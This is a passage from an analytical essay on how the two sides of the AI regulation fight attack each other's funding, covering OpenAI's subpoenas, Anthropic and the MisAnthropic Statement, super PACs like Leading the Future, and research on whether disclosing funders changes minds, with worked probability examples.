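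But only a small number of OpenAI's thousands of employees donated, and one man gave most of the money. Several of the donors work on safety, so they aren't typical of the company. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that people with such rare skills are in a position to disagree with their employer. The donations show that an OpenAI salary doesn't determine a person's views on regulation, but they are weak evidence of what most employees think.

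OpenAI employees briefly supplied a large share of Guardrails Alliance's funding. The two employees whose gifts appeared in its filings had given $205,000 of the $742,000 its super PAC had raised by the end of June, or a bit more than a quarter. By October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) put the total for the super PAC and its nonprofit at $11.7 million, of which the employees' known gifts were about 2%. Gage lists the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors among the group's other backers.

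Curi also reported that Brockman had dropped plans for a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, in part because of the revolt inside OpenAI. Safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the year's races. At least some of this money was a response to the industry's political spending. One of the donors, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community. He said he started giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he didn't want candidates to be afraid to talk about AI.

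### Donors who own shares in AI companies

The answer to O'Leary's question about stakes in competitors is yes for several groups. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. Moskovitz was also an early investor, and his foundation has supported the Center for AI Safety and much of the rest of the field. Curi says Coefficient Giving has close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

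This is a conflict of interest, and the groups ought to mention it when they lobby, but it is less clear which way it would bias them. A law that raised OpenAI's costs more than Anthropic's would presumably make these investors richer, while one that slowed down every frontier developer would make them poorer. Tallinn signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and funds efforts to restrict AI development, even though restrictions could reduce the value of his own investment in it. Moskovitz and his wife have pledged to give away most of their fortune, so much of any gain from Anthropic should end up with charities. But those charities may include the same safety groups, which would give the groups their own reason to hope that Anthropic does well.

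The public can't tell how much either man's stake is worth today, because private companies don't have to publish a list of their shareholders. When Anthropic sells shares to the public, its prospectus will have to name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares, but smaller holdings could stay private.

### The claims, one by one

In this table, "unsupported" means that the people making the claim have not produced good evidence for it, not that it has been proved wrong.

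| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Musk has funded a group that criticizes OpenAI | Supported, for the past | His gifts to the Future of Life Institute |
| Musk paid for the campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring or for SB 53 | Unsupported | Several groups deny it, and no payment has surfaced |
| Musk has a working relationship with a sponsor of SB 1047 | Supported for 2023 to 2025, unknown now | Hendrycks's role at xAI |
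| Meta pays OpenAI's critics | Unsupported | The known messages concern Musk's bid, his politics and his lawsuit |
| Anthropic pays for advocacy for AI regulation | Supported | $40 million to Public First Action |
| Anthropic paid for Bores's election campaign | Partly supported | Its chief executive and staff gave to committees on his side, but the company says its own gifts excluded elections |
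| Anthropic funds or directs Encode | Unsupported | Encode bans corporate money, though it takes gifts from staff |
| The critics' donors own shares in a competitor | Supported for some groups | Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, but the present value of their stakes is unknown |
| The critics hide who funds them | Partly supported | Encode names its main institutional funders without amounts, while Public First Action names almost nobody |
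| A rival secretly funds the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Unknown | Its donors are not public, and OpenAI's one published clue was a mistake |

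## Do supporters of regulation use the same tactic?

Supporters of AI regulation also attack their opponents over who funds them, and some have built whole campaigns around this. They usually target Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman fund. They generally have better evidence than OpenAI had about Encode, because a super PAC must name its donors. But they often overstate that evidence by treating an executive's donation as his company's, and they are inconsistent about which AI money they object to.

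### Making AI money "toxic"

Guardrails Alliance is the most open about what it is doing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance* that the group launched in June 2026 with $5 million from tech workers and unions, to counter more than $100 million from Silicon Valley. Gage quotes the group as saying its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic".

Guardrails Alliance wants candidates to fear having the industry's donors on their side, which reverses the strategy that Leading the Future copied from Fairshake. In October 2026 it announced $1.2 million of advertising against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had backed. They were Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, both Republicans, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) noted that the group had criticized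 Leading the Future for taking its money from the industry.

On the same day, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that Guardrails Action, which appears to be a sister organization, had warned politicians in a letter of "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulations. This is a threat, but it at least concerns policy, and a candidate can avoid the opposition by changing position. Candidates have much less control over who supports them. Flint, Feely and Gomez could have disowned Leading the Future's help but couldn't have stopped it.

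The slogan also fits Guardrails Alliance's own finances badly. Employees of AI companies are among the group's donors, so "AI money" can't mean all money earned from AI. The group could reasonably answer that an engineer who pays for stricter rules on their own employer is different from an investor who pays to avoid them. But then it is objecting to what the donors want, and it has to argue about those aims as well.

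### Bleeding the Future

QuitGPT, which organized a boycott of ChatGPT, runs a campaign called Bleeding the Future that asks politicians to pledge to reject the super PAC Leading the Future. More than 50 organizations have joined, and Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan have signed the pledge. Casar said the effort to make the super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC" was having an impact, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026). AIPAC is a pro-Israel lobbying group whose election spending many progressives oppose.

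QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* opens with the claim that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC. Palantir is a data analysis company with large military contracts. Further down, the page correctly lists the backers, including Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and Marc Andreessen. These are individuals, and OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs.

The slogan has some basis. Brockman helps run OpenAI, and Chris Lehane had input into the super PAC's creation, according to Lapowsky. That is a closer tie than Jaan Tallinn's to Anthropic, where he owns shares but has no job. Still, QuitGPT makes the same kind of mistake as a critic who calls Tallinn's grants Anthropic's money. Its petition, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, also gives at least one figure that is wrong or rounded up. It describes a $200 million super PAC, while Curi put the amount raised at just over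 $140 million in October 2026.

QuitGPT does discuss policy. It says the donors have tried to ban all state AI laws and to win legal immunity for AI companies if their products kill people, and it links to sources for both claims. Other items on its list, such as military contracts, concern the donors' businesses more than what the super PAC has asked Congress to do. QuitGPT also says the main goal is to "destroy AI regulation by any means", but Leading the Future says it supports federal regulation. When the network launched, Fortune (2025) quoted it as opposing policies that "stifle innovation" or help China to overtake the United States in AI. QuitGPT may be right to suspect that the federal rules would be weak, but it would have to show this from the network's proposals rather than from its list of donors.

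Some of the politicians who signed went further than QuitGPT. Angela Gonzales-Torres, who was running against Gomez, mentioned a recent warehouse fire in the district and said that Leading the Future would bring "similar disasters" through its support for data centres. She gave no evidence connecting the fire to the super PAC or its donors.

### Running against the super PACs

An attack from an industry committee can serve as a kind of endorsement for a candidate. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, told Quartz that he preferred to be on "the right side of history and the wrong side of this PAC". He had a good factual basis for saying this, because the PAC, Leading the Future, had publicly targeted him, and voters could read the law he had sponsored and decide whether they agreed with it.

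But Bores also benefited from AI money, both from the Public First network and from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Micah Lasher beat him in the Democratic primary. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher addressed "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech and said he wouldn't take his cues from either.

This was more even-handed than most attacks on AI money, but it wasn't quite accurate. Fortune attributed $27 million in spending to the two companies, but the money came through political committees with many donors. Anthropic had barred the use of its own donations in elections, and OpenAI denies making any. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two main networks, so the $27 million presumably includes other committees.

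Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also applied the argument to the industry in general. In April, Good Morning America (2026) reported on politicians who wanted their colleagues to refuse AI donations, and quoted her as saying that "their money will end up being toxic anyway". QuitGPT's pledge is narrower. Its petition is titled "No AI money in politics", but it asks politicians to reject only Leading the Future, so they can still welcome help from Public First and its donors at Anthropic. QuitGPT justifies this by calling Leading the Future the largest AI super PAC and the "worst of the worst". That choice is defensible, but a voter who read only the title would expect a broader promise.

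### Influencers, a news site and a fake account

Supporters of regulation have their strongest case when an audience doesn't know that somebody is paying. The best example is Build American AI. When the group launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its plans for advertisements promoting the laws the industry wanted, but the group also paid influencers who hid its role from their followers.

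A follower who learns that the influencers were paid has good reason to reconsider, because what looked like a friend's opinion was an advertisement. But the payment doesn't show that the message was false. QuitGPT says the influencers were stoking fear of an AI arms race with China, and whether that fear is justified depends on what Chinese companies can do.

QuitGPT lists two other examples, with weaker support. The first is Acutus, a site where it says AI poses as human journalists and publishes pro-AI propaganda with Leading the Future's money. QuitGPT links to a Model Republic article, but the headline says only that the super PAC "appears" to be using the site. The second is an X account called "Jonathan Doomer", which Leading the Future allegedly ran to make safety activists look violent. For this, QuitGPT links to a post by The Midas Project.

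QuitGPT writes that watchdogs and journalists have "caught" the network "allegedly" doing these things, which implies proof while admitting there may be none. The two allegations may not be independent, since Tyler Johnston runs The Midas Project and also writes for Model Republic. Secretly posing as a violent opponent would be far worse than failing to label an advertisement, so the accusation needs better evidence, such as account records or payments.

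### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a large group of academics, campaigners and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while it weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

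The signatories attribute Anthropic's talk of safety to its commercial and political ambitions, as David Sacks had done a year earlier. This isn't strictly a linkage claim, because nobody is accusing Anthropic of secretly working for someone else.

The signatories rarely agree about AI. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Others include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, several of the world's best-known mathematicians, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts freely downloadable models. Tyler Johnston also signed. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that there were more than 1,000 signatories.

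The phrase "self-serving regulation" probably made it easier for accelerationists and safety campaigners to sign the same text. It can mean rules so strict that only rich companies can follow them, as an accelerationist might read it, or rules so weak that Anthropic hardly has to change, as a safety campaigner might. The Center for AI Safety seems to have meant the second. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center said Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleged.

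The center also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to stock market investors as a core advantage, and of removing from its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, its commitments to pause unilaterally. The policy sets out when the company will strengthen its safeguards or slow down. Readers can check both charges against what Anthropic has published.

Critics with different priorities had already objected to the policy change. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thought the company had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that chatbots do now.

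The charge about lobbying is harder to assess. Anthropic did ask California to drop SB 1047's provisions for enforcement before any harm occurred, but it later endorsed SB 53. A defender could say that the company was trading a strong bill with little chance of becoming law for a weaker one with a better chance. Newsom vetoed the weakened SB 1047 anyway, so nobody can tell whether this was good judgment. Axios reported that the company's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and White House officials, but lobbying disclosures don't show what they asked for.

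### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic had defended itself against similar criticism in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its Responsible Scaling Policy. These measures are relevant to whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals, but they don't address the complaint that the policy had become weaker.

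Its better defence is its argument, made since its early years, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for some of the leading developers to care about safety. On this view, warning about a technology while building it isn't hypocritical, and a company that stopped alone would only let a less careful one take the lead. Dario Amodei's call in September for all the leading companies to slow down together fits this reasoning. The signatories could reply that every company in a race can say the same thing, and that you would expect a company that cared more about winning to drop a promise to pause. But they didn't make that case in their statement, which is only a few sentences long.

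Some of Anthropic's defenders have simply vouched for its character. When Sacks attacked the company in October 2025, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called it "one of the good guys", according to 404 Media. Such praise is no more useful as evidence than an attack on the company's motives.

### Could a competitor be behind the statement?

A critic could use several facts to tie the statement to a competitor. Igor Babuschkin, one of the signatories, co-founded Musk's xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised it. Limits on downloadable models would hurt Hugging Face. Tim Estes signed as chairman of the Alliance for a Better Future, and Gage lists a group of that name among Leading the Future's allies, although the shared name doesn't prove they are the same organization. The timing also suited Anthropic's rivals, since bad publicity could do the most damage just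 before the share sale.

None of this shows that a rival paid for the statement or influenced it. Babuschkin now runs another company, but most of the mathematicians and philosophers on the list have no obvious stake in who wins the AI market. The center's known funding also points away from a rival, since much of it came from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. The timing has an innocent explanation too, because investors are most likely to notice a warning on the day before a share sale.

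A post on effective altruism's own discussion forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, had already accused Anthropic of weak governance and of letting fundraising and competition drive its decisions, so the signatories also didn't need a rival to supply their complaints.

The Center for AI Safety could have been clearer about its own part. On the day of publication, it wrote in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" a coalition in signing. Six days later, it wrote in its newsletter that it had led the statement. The center wasn't hiding its role, since the statement's website gave contact addresses at the center's domain, but "joined" understated it.

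Hendrycks has also claimed that some safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared for their relationships or funding. This is plausible, because donors with stakes in Anthropic pay for much of the field and evaluators need the company's cooperation. But he named no groups, so nobody can check the claim, and a group that didn't sign may have disagreed. Like Ann O'Leary's complaint that OpenAI's critics were dodging questions about their funding, the claim suggests that money explains how a group behaves but doesn't show that it does.

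### How the two sides compare

| Accusation | Evidence offered | Did the accusers answer the other side's argument? | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI about Encode and other nonprofits | A court brief, shared opposition to the restructuring, Musk's dealings with Zuckerberg | Not in the subpoenas; OpenAI argued separately for its changes to SB 53 | Subpoenas and public posts |
| Sacks about Anthropic | A speech and support for SB 53 | Partly, with an argument about compliance costs | Public posts |
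| Guardrails Alliance about candidates with industry support | Leading the Future's spending and donors | Partly, by demanding safety rules | Advertising; a related group sent a warning letter |
| QuitGPT about Leading the Future | Named donors, press reports and unproved allegations | Partly, on state laws and liability | Pledge and petition |
| MisAnthropic signatories about Anthropic | Changes to its safety policy, its pitch to investors, its lobbying | Only briefly | Open letter |

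Supporters of regulation have better evidence than their opponents, largely because election law lets them look up who funds Leading the Future. OpenAI couldn't look up who funded Encode, and nobody can look up most of the donors to Public First Action. Where there is no public record, as with the fake account or Hendrycks's unnamed groups, supporters have been about as willing as their opponents to make accusations before they have evidence. Sacks made an equally bold claim when he called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy", even though Anthropic had asked legislators to weaken the first of the major state bills.

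Neither side answers the other's arguments very well. Supporters of regulation have a partial excuse when responding to Leading the Future, because its advertisements often don't mention AI and so contain no argument about AI policy to answer. Opponents of regulation don't have that excuse when responding to Anthropic, which has explained its position at length, or to Encode, which was campaigning for a bill that anyone could read.

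The largest difference is that OpenAI subpoenaed small organizations, and it requested much more than information about Musk's money. QuitGPT and the MisAnthropic signatories can embarrass a company, but they can't force it to hand over documents. The companies they target are also far richer than they are. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the day after the MisAnthropic statement appeared, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

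The closest equivalent on the other side is Campaign Legal Center's complaint to the Federal Election Commission about Leading the Future's committees, which could lead to an official investigation. But Campaign Legal Center is a campaign finance watchdog, not an AI safety group, and it accused the committees of breaking a particular disclosure rule. The commission also has to decide whether to act on the complaint, while OpenAI's lawyers could send their subpoenas without first getting a judge's approval.

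## Does pointing to a critic's funding change minds, and should it?

Both sides talk about their opponents' money because they expect it to change minds, and experiments suggest that it can. People believe a scientist much less once they learn that a company with a stake in the findings pays him. Telling voters who funds a political advertisement has smaller and less consistent effects. None of these experiments used a message about AI, so they are only a rough guide to how people react when OpenAI links Encode to Musk, or when QuitGPT links a candidate to Leading the Future.

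Whether a critic's funding should change people's minds depends mostly on whether they can check the critic's claims themselves or have to take the critic's word for them.

### Attacks on a scientist's motives

An ad hominem attack targets the person making a claim instead of the claim. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such attacks do as much damage as criticism of the evidence.

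The researchers gave 439 American college students a series of short scientific claims, each from a named researcher. According to a Dr. Martinez, for example, a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Half of the claims that mattered for the experiment appeared alone, and the other half came with a sentence that undermined them, such as one saying that Martinez had used no control group, or that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for over eight years. The students rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". The researchers then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states.

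| What the extra sentence said | Students: shift against the claim | Adults: shift against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The research had a flaw | 0.63 points (d = 0.44) | 0.57 points (d = 0.39) |
| An interested company paid the scientist | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
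| The scientist's university had low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Colleagues thought the scientist was sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

d is the shift divided by the standard deviation of the answers, and researchers usually call a d of about 0.5 medium. Among the adults, the conflict of interest looks more damaging than the flaw, but the difference was small and could be due to chance. In both groups the two did about equal damage. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to do more.

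Attacks on the scientist's competence had no reliable effect, which is odd, because a sloppy researcher is quite likely to be wrong. People seem to have reacted much more to the suspicion that the scientist was dishonest than to the suspicion that he was mistaken. If audiences treat AI policy the same way, a company that convinces them a critic works for a rival could do as much damage as one that finds an error in the critic's argument, and with much less work.

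The experiment differs from a real dispute in ways that probably made the attack more effective. The researchers stated the conflict of interest as fact, and there was no accuser with interests of their own. They also chose claims participants would know nothing about, some of them invented, so nobody had a firm opinion to defend. In a blog post about the results, Barnes and the other researchers said they wanted to see the effect replicated with different materials and methods.

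Expertise may matter too. Barnes and colleagues mention an earlier study by Wolters and others in which the quality of a researcher's methods influenced participants much more than the source of funding. Barnes and colleagues thought this might be because the participants were scientists, or because the study measured something different. Legislative staff who know a subject well might therefore be harder to sway by claims about funding than the general public, though neither study tested them.

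It was sensible for the participants to trust Martinez less when his income depended on the product, because they had no data on foot powder and no way to get any, only his word. The experiment can't show whether they just stopped relying on him or also took the payment as a sign that the claim was false. To find out, the researchers would have needed a group that rated the same claim without any scientist's name attached.

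Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites accuse biomedical science of being full of conflicts of interest. Drug companies do pay many researchers, so some of these accusations are true. But the payments don't make vaccines dangerous, and a reader who decides that vaccines are unsafe because a company paid for a safety study will end up with a false belief.

### Hidden sponsors in political advertising

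Groups with vague names run many of the attack ads in American elections. Researchers have tested whether hiding the real sponsor makes these ads more effective, and whether revealing the donors makes them less effective.

Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov showed people the same attack with no sponsor, with the opposing candidate as sponsor, or with a fictitious group called Citizens for a Better State Government as sponsor. The attack worked better when it came from the group than from the candidate. Washington Monthly's *Are attack ads by independent groups more effective* (2012) attributes this to backlash against the candidate, not to the group's name making the message more convincing. Some viewers turned against a candidate who attacked an opponent, but a candidate whose allies made the attack avoided that backlash.

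*Ads and Editorials* (Lesenyie, 2024) reviews experiments in which people who liked the National Rifle Association (NRA) found an endorsement from a made-up group, Citizens for a Safer America, just as persuasive as one from the NRA. In other experiments, Lesenyie found that the federal style of disclaimer, which names the committee but not its donors, usually made no difference compared with no disclaimer.

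Naming the donors can have a larger effect. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, used a real advertisement from Missouri's 2010 Senate race, in which the super PAC American Crossroads attacked the Democratic candidate, Robin Carnahan. Viewers who learned about the donors supported Carnahan more afterwards.

The effect depended on how participants learned about the attack ad's funding. Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013) reports that in the experiment, which had 1,213 participants, a plain list of the five largest donors and their contributions weakened the attack, while a news article naming the top donors had no apparent effect. An article about the group keeping its donors secret weakened the attack most.

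If secrecy hurts a safety group more than any particular donor does, the group loses less by publishing its funders, as Encode did, than by refusing to. In that case, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary also made an effective attack when she said that the company's critics were dodging questions about their money, and she didn't have to name a donor to make it.

But later evidence points the other way. In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) showed 2,020 people recruited online an ad in which a made-up group attacked a fictional state senator. Ending the ad with a statement that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors" did not weaken it. When the narrator instead named four donors who had each given between $1.1 million and $3 million, viewers were more willing to vote for the senator than those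 who saw the nondisclosure statement.

Even naming the donors didn't help Erickson much. His rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale in every version, and the version with the donors' names didn't differ reliably from the one with no disclaimer. Only 16% of participants said they would vote for him. The researchers suspected that most viewers didn't notice a single, subtle sentence about secrecy, which may be why the newspaper article in the Missouri experiment did better. They also noted that the advertisement mentioned "special interests", so viewers in every group may already have been thinking about money.

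Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found a stronger effect. Disclosure removed the advantage that an unknown group's attacks had over a candidate's. But groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones. Someone who uses funding to judge bias should presumably trust a group more when its money comes from thousands of small donations. These participants may have reacted to the mention of money without thinking much about whose money it was. The result is discouraging for a group like Ekō, which says it relies mostly on small donations.

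Lesenyie's own experiment also included an argument for the other side. He showed 327 students real advertisements about three California ballot measures, one of them on labelling genetically modified food. Some students first read a mock newspaper editorial that took the opposite position, and some saw a version of the advertisement that named a funder with a good reputation. The editorial changed support for all three measures, while naming the funder had small and inconsistent effects.

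The students were mostly liberal and better informed than average. The editorials also appeared to come from well-known news outlets, whose reputation may explain part of the effect. Still, the result suggests that a good argument can matter more than information about funding when people get both. By contrast, Barnes's participants got at most one sentence of criticism.

The effects in advertising may also be smaller because viewers expect an interested party to pay for a political advertisement. They expect a scientist to be neutral, so learning about a payment surprises them more. If this is right, linkage claims should hurt Encode or METR more than Leading the Future, which nobody expects to be neutral. A safety group depends much more on people believing it is sincere.

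### Following the money as a shortcut

Few voters have time to read a bill, so knowing who supports it can be useful. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated ballot initiatives about insurance. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters and found that badly informed people who knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed ones. In *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?*, a later piece for a general audience, he wrote that people vote more like informed citizens when they can easily "follow the money".

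This is probably the best argument for talking about funding. But the shortcut worked because the insurance industry's position was public and voters could guess what it wanted. A linkage claim is an allegation about a hidden relationship, and it may be false. The AI industry is also more divided than the insurance industry was. A voter who hears that Anthropic supports SB 53 and that OpenAI wanted to change it learns little more than that two rich companies disagree. The shortcut is even less useful for SB 315, which both companies backed.

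The shortcut also may not help people get what they want. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 voters leaving polling places in San Diego in November 2008. They asked about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to get half their energy from renewable sources by 2025. One wealthy man, Peter Sperling, paid for most of the campaign in favour, and the state's big utilities opposed it.

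Voters who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted like those who knew basic facts about it, much as Lupia would have predicted. But Burnett and colleagues also compared people's votes with the energy policies they said they wanted. People who knew the facts or the utilities' position did not vote more consistently with their own preferences than people who knew neither. Most voters in every group voted consistently with their preferences.

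The comparison isn't perfect because, as Burnett and colleagues acknowledge, someone could want more renewable energy and still think Proposition 7 was a bad way to get it. Both studies also surveyed voters without randomly assigning who received information, so those who knew an industry's position may have differed in other ways too. The San Diego result does show that knowing who is on each side can lead people to vote confidently, and as a well-informed person would, without necessarily making their decision better.

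### When is it reasonable to discount a critic?

Logicians traditionally call an argument based on somebody's situation or interests a circumstantial ad hominem. Textbooks often list it as a fallacy, but the philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote extensively about ad hominem arguments, thought it could be a legitimate reason for doubt. The argument fails when people treat that doubt as a refutation.

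Funding matters most when people have to rely on testimony. If METR reports the results of a test that only METR could run, readers have to trust that it ran the test properly and didn't soften the conclusions, so it is fair to ask about its dependence on the company for access. Similarly, Tyler Johnston drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, which readers couldn't hear for themselves. If a competitor had been paying him, readers would have had good reason to want another source.

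Funding hardly matters when people can check an argument. Supporters of SB 53 said that its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anyone can confirm this in the statute, and it would be true even if Musk had paid Encode to say it. Similarly, opponents of SB 1047 who said that its shutdown rule was ambiguous were right about the early draft, whatever investments they had.

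Most arguments about legislation mix the two. Yann LeCun's warning that liability would stop companies from releasing open models was partly reasoning, which outsiders could follow, and partly a prediction about how companies like Meta, his employer, would behave. His job was a reason to be careful with the prediction, because Meta would benefit if legislators believed it, but it also gave him some knowledge of how Meta makes such decisions. A legislator who ignored everyone with a stake in AI would be ignoring most of the people who understand how to train a model.

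An argument can mislead by omission even when readers can check everything it says. A paid advocate may quote a bill accurately but leave out a clause that undermines the case, and readers who verify the quotation may not notice. Funding is therefore a good reason to read the other side's argument before deciding. It can also help a busy legislator choose which claims to check first, as long as the legislator does check them.

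The same standard applies to companies. OpenAI has an obvious interest in laws that affect it, and people presumably take this into account when it speaks. A front group avoids that scepticism by hiding who is behind it. Exposing a real tie removes this unfair advantage, which is a good reason to do it. But it doesn't justify trusting the front group less than the company that funds it, and people still listen to what companies say about bills.

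### How much should a linkage claim count?

Suppose a legislator has to rely on an expert's word about whether a bill is needed, and starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is. An independent expert would endorse the bill 80% of the time if it is needed and 20% of the time if it isn't. In 100 cases like this, the bill is needed in 50, and the expert endorses it in 40 of those. The expert also endorses it in 10 of the 50 cases where it isn't needed. So 40 of the 50 endorsements are correct, and hearing one should raise the legislator's belief from 50% to 80%.

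Now suppose the expert is a paid advocate who endorses the bill 90% of the time whether or not it is needed. That makes 45 correct endorsements and 45 mistaken ones, so after an endorsement the legislator should still think there is a 50% chance that the bill is needed.

Learning that someone is paying the expert cancels the support that the endorsement seemed to give, but it isn't evidence against the bill, so the legislator ends up at 50%. To conclude that the bill is unnecessary, the legislator would need some other reason, such as a flaw in the text or an expert on the other side. The anti-vaccine websites mistake a loss of support for evidence against a claim, and it is easy to do the same by accident when a news story has just embarrassed a bill's supporters.

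The legislator often won't know whether the expert is independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the expert is a paid advocate. The chance of an endorsement is then 83% if the bill is needed (70% of 80, plus 30% of 90) and 41% if it isn't (70% of 20, plus 30% of 90). After an endorsement, the chance that the bill is needed is about 67% (83 divided by the sum of 83 and 41).

| Chance that the expert is a paid advocate | Belief that the bill is needed, after an endorsement |
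|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 100% | 50% |

An unproven 30% suspicion that an expert is a paid advocate therefore does more than two-fifths of the damage that proof would do. The share is higher than 30% because paid advocates endorse the bill more often than independent experts do, so the endorsement itself raises the chance that the expert is a paid advocate from 30% to about 44%.

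The first doubts also do the most damage. Going from no suspicion to 10% lowers the legislator's belief by five points, while going from 50% to 100% lowers it by only eleven. A vague rumour therefore hurts a critic most when everyone trusts them, and a company can benefit from it without proving anything. This helps explain why denials matter to the accused groups, even when the groups can't fully prove them.

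### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that payment determines what the advocate says, but funders often look for people who already agree with them. Dan Hendrycks was warning about AI before Gray Swan existed, and Nathan Calvin would presumably not have joined Encode if he had thought AI was harmless. If an expert reached a conclusion independently and a donor offered money afterwards, the expert's judgment is still some evidence for that conclusion.

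How much a funded expert's endorsement should count depends on how the donor found the expert. Suppose a donor can choose from ten independent experts, each with the same 80% and 20% chances as before, and funds one who likes the bill. If the bill isn't needed, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will endorse it by mistake. If the bill is needed, at least one will almost certainly endorse it. Hearing from the funded expert should therefore move the legislator only from 50% to about 53%, even though the expert is sincere.

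So sincerity doesn't fully answer a complaint about funding, because donors can shape a debate by deciding which honest people get to work on it full-time. The best remedy is to find out what the other nine experts think. The survey of AI researchers that Scott Alexander cited is therefore better evidence of concern about AI than any number of statements from funded groups, though it helps little in judging a particular bill.

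Shared funding matters for a related reason. If two independent experts endorse the bill, the legislator's belief should rise to 94%. If both are repeating one analysis from an organization that their common donor supports, they count as one opinion, and the belief should stay at 80%. This can happen without anyone lying or taking orders. Coefficient Giving has supported much of the AI safety field, so it makes sense to ask whether ten groups that sign a letter did their own work. But a common donor doesn't prove that they copied one another, just as having the same members doesn't prove that two trade associations did.

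When people speak against their own financial interests, as the OpenAI employees who gave money to support regulation probably did, it should count in their favour. So should a company's request for a rule that would hurt it more than its competitors, although outsiders may find it hard to tell which company a rule would hurt most.

The example also doesn't specify who accuses the expert. A company that opposes the bill benefits from the accusation, so it might accuse the expert whether or not the claim is true. Suppose the legislator initially sees a 10% chance that the claim is true, and the company would make the accusation 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The accusation should raise the legislator's suspicion to only about 14%, and lower their belief in the bill from 75% to 73%.

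A careful accuser deserves much more attention. If the company would make a false accusation only 5% of the time, the suspicion should rise to 67% and belief in the bill should fall to about 57%. Which of these figures is closer to reality depends on the accuser's record. OpenAI suspected a tie between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because of a property company named after a street, which suggests it didn't need much evidence. QuitGPT's unproved allegation about a fake activist account deserves the same caution.

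Few people will make these adjustments. Someone who sees a headline about "Anthropic allies" may never learn who first claimed the connection, and may later remember it as a fact. The accusation then affects readers more like the sentence about Dr. Martinez's consulting job, which participants had no reason to question. Publications can reduce this problem by stating near the top of an article who made the accusation, what interests the accuser has, and what evidence there is.

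Supporters of a bill can make a similar mistake. When a company answers an argument by asking who paid for it, they may conclude that the company has no better answer and that the bill must be good. But a company might also attack the funding of a bad bill's supporters, because doing so takes little effort and sometimes works. OpenAI's subpoena to Encode gave legislators some evidence of how OpenAI treats its critics, but almost none about whether California needed SB 53.

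## What has the tactic done to laws, elections and the debate?

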